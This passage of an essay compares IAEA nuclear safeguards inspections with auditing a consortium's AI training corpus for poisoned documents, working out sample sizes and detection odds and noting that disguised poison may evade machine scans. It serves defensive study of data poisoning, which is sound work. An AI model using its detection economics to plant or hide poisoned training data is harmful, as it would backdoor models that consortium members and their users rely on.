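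In 2025, IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The uniform sample in the reference case contains about 5,000 documents for every seal they checked that year.

Nuclear inspectors also know what a suspicious item looks like. They compare a container's declared weight or radiation with their own measurement, and count a large enough difference as a defect. The glossary still separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it, which is equivalent to the recognition rate. It warns that the real detection probability may fall short of the 20%, 50% or 90% in the plan. A physicist can usually estimate the chance of identification from an instrument's known error, but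 nobody can do that for a program that searches for poison of an unknown design.

When a precise measurement takes too long, inspectors use two methods. *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (Abbas and Peerani, 2023) includes a chapter by Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger on this practice. A quick, rough method covers many items and catches containers missing most of their contents. A slow, exact method covers fewer items and can also catch containers missing only a little. The best number of checks for each method is roughly proportional to the amount of material missing from the items it is meant to catch, so the slow method needs relatively few.

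A machine census followed by human reading has the same structure, but the economics are less favourable to the auditor. A state that takes only a little from each container has to tamper with many more of them to get the same total, so a small, exact sample is more likely to include one. A poisoner may be able to disguise the documents without writing any more of them. If only expert readers can see through the disguise, and the consortium can afford a million expert readings, the detection probability is again 2.5%.

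The IAEA emphasises the assurance that safeguards give to other states more than deterrence. It says that the risk of early detection discourages diversion, but that this matters in very few cases, if any. A consortium might reasonably take the same view, since most of its members will probably be honest and will mainly want to know whether they can use the model.

Assurance also depends on access. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board in June, reports that Iran had kept inspectors away from nearly all its sites. The IAEA therefore could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A data auditor should likewise draw no conclusion about any part of the corpus that a member closes to inspection.

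A consortium can also borrow a method from nuclear inspections. If a reactor's core has stayed under seal since the last full inspection, the IAEA doesn't have to open it and measure the fuel again. Published hashes can similarly show which documents haven't changed since the last audit. If nine-tenths of the corpus for a second model is unchanged, readers can concentrate on the billion new documents, where a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned ones takes about 12 million readings. The old documents keep whatever assurance the first audit gave them, including its 5% chance of a miss. It would still be sensible to run each new detection program over the whole corpus, because the earlier readers may not have known what to look for and machine reading costs so little.
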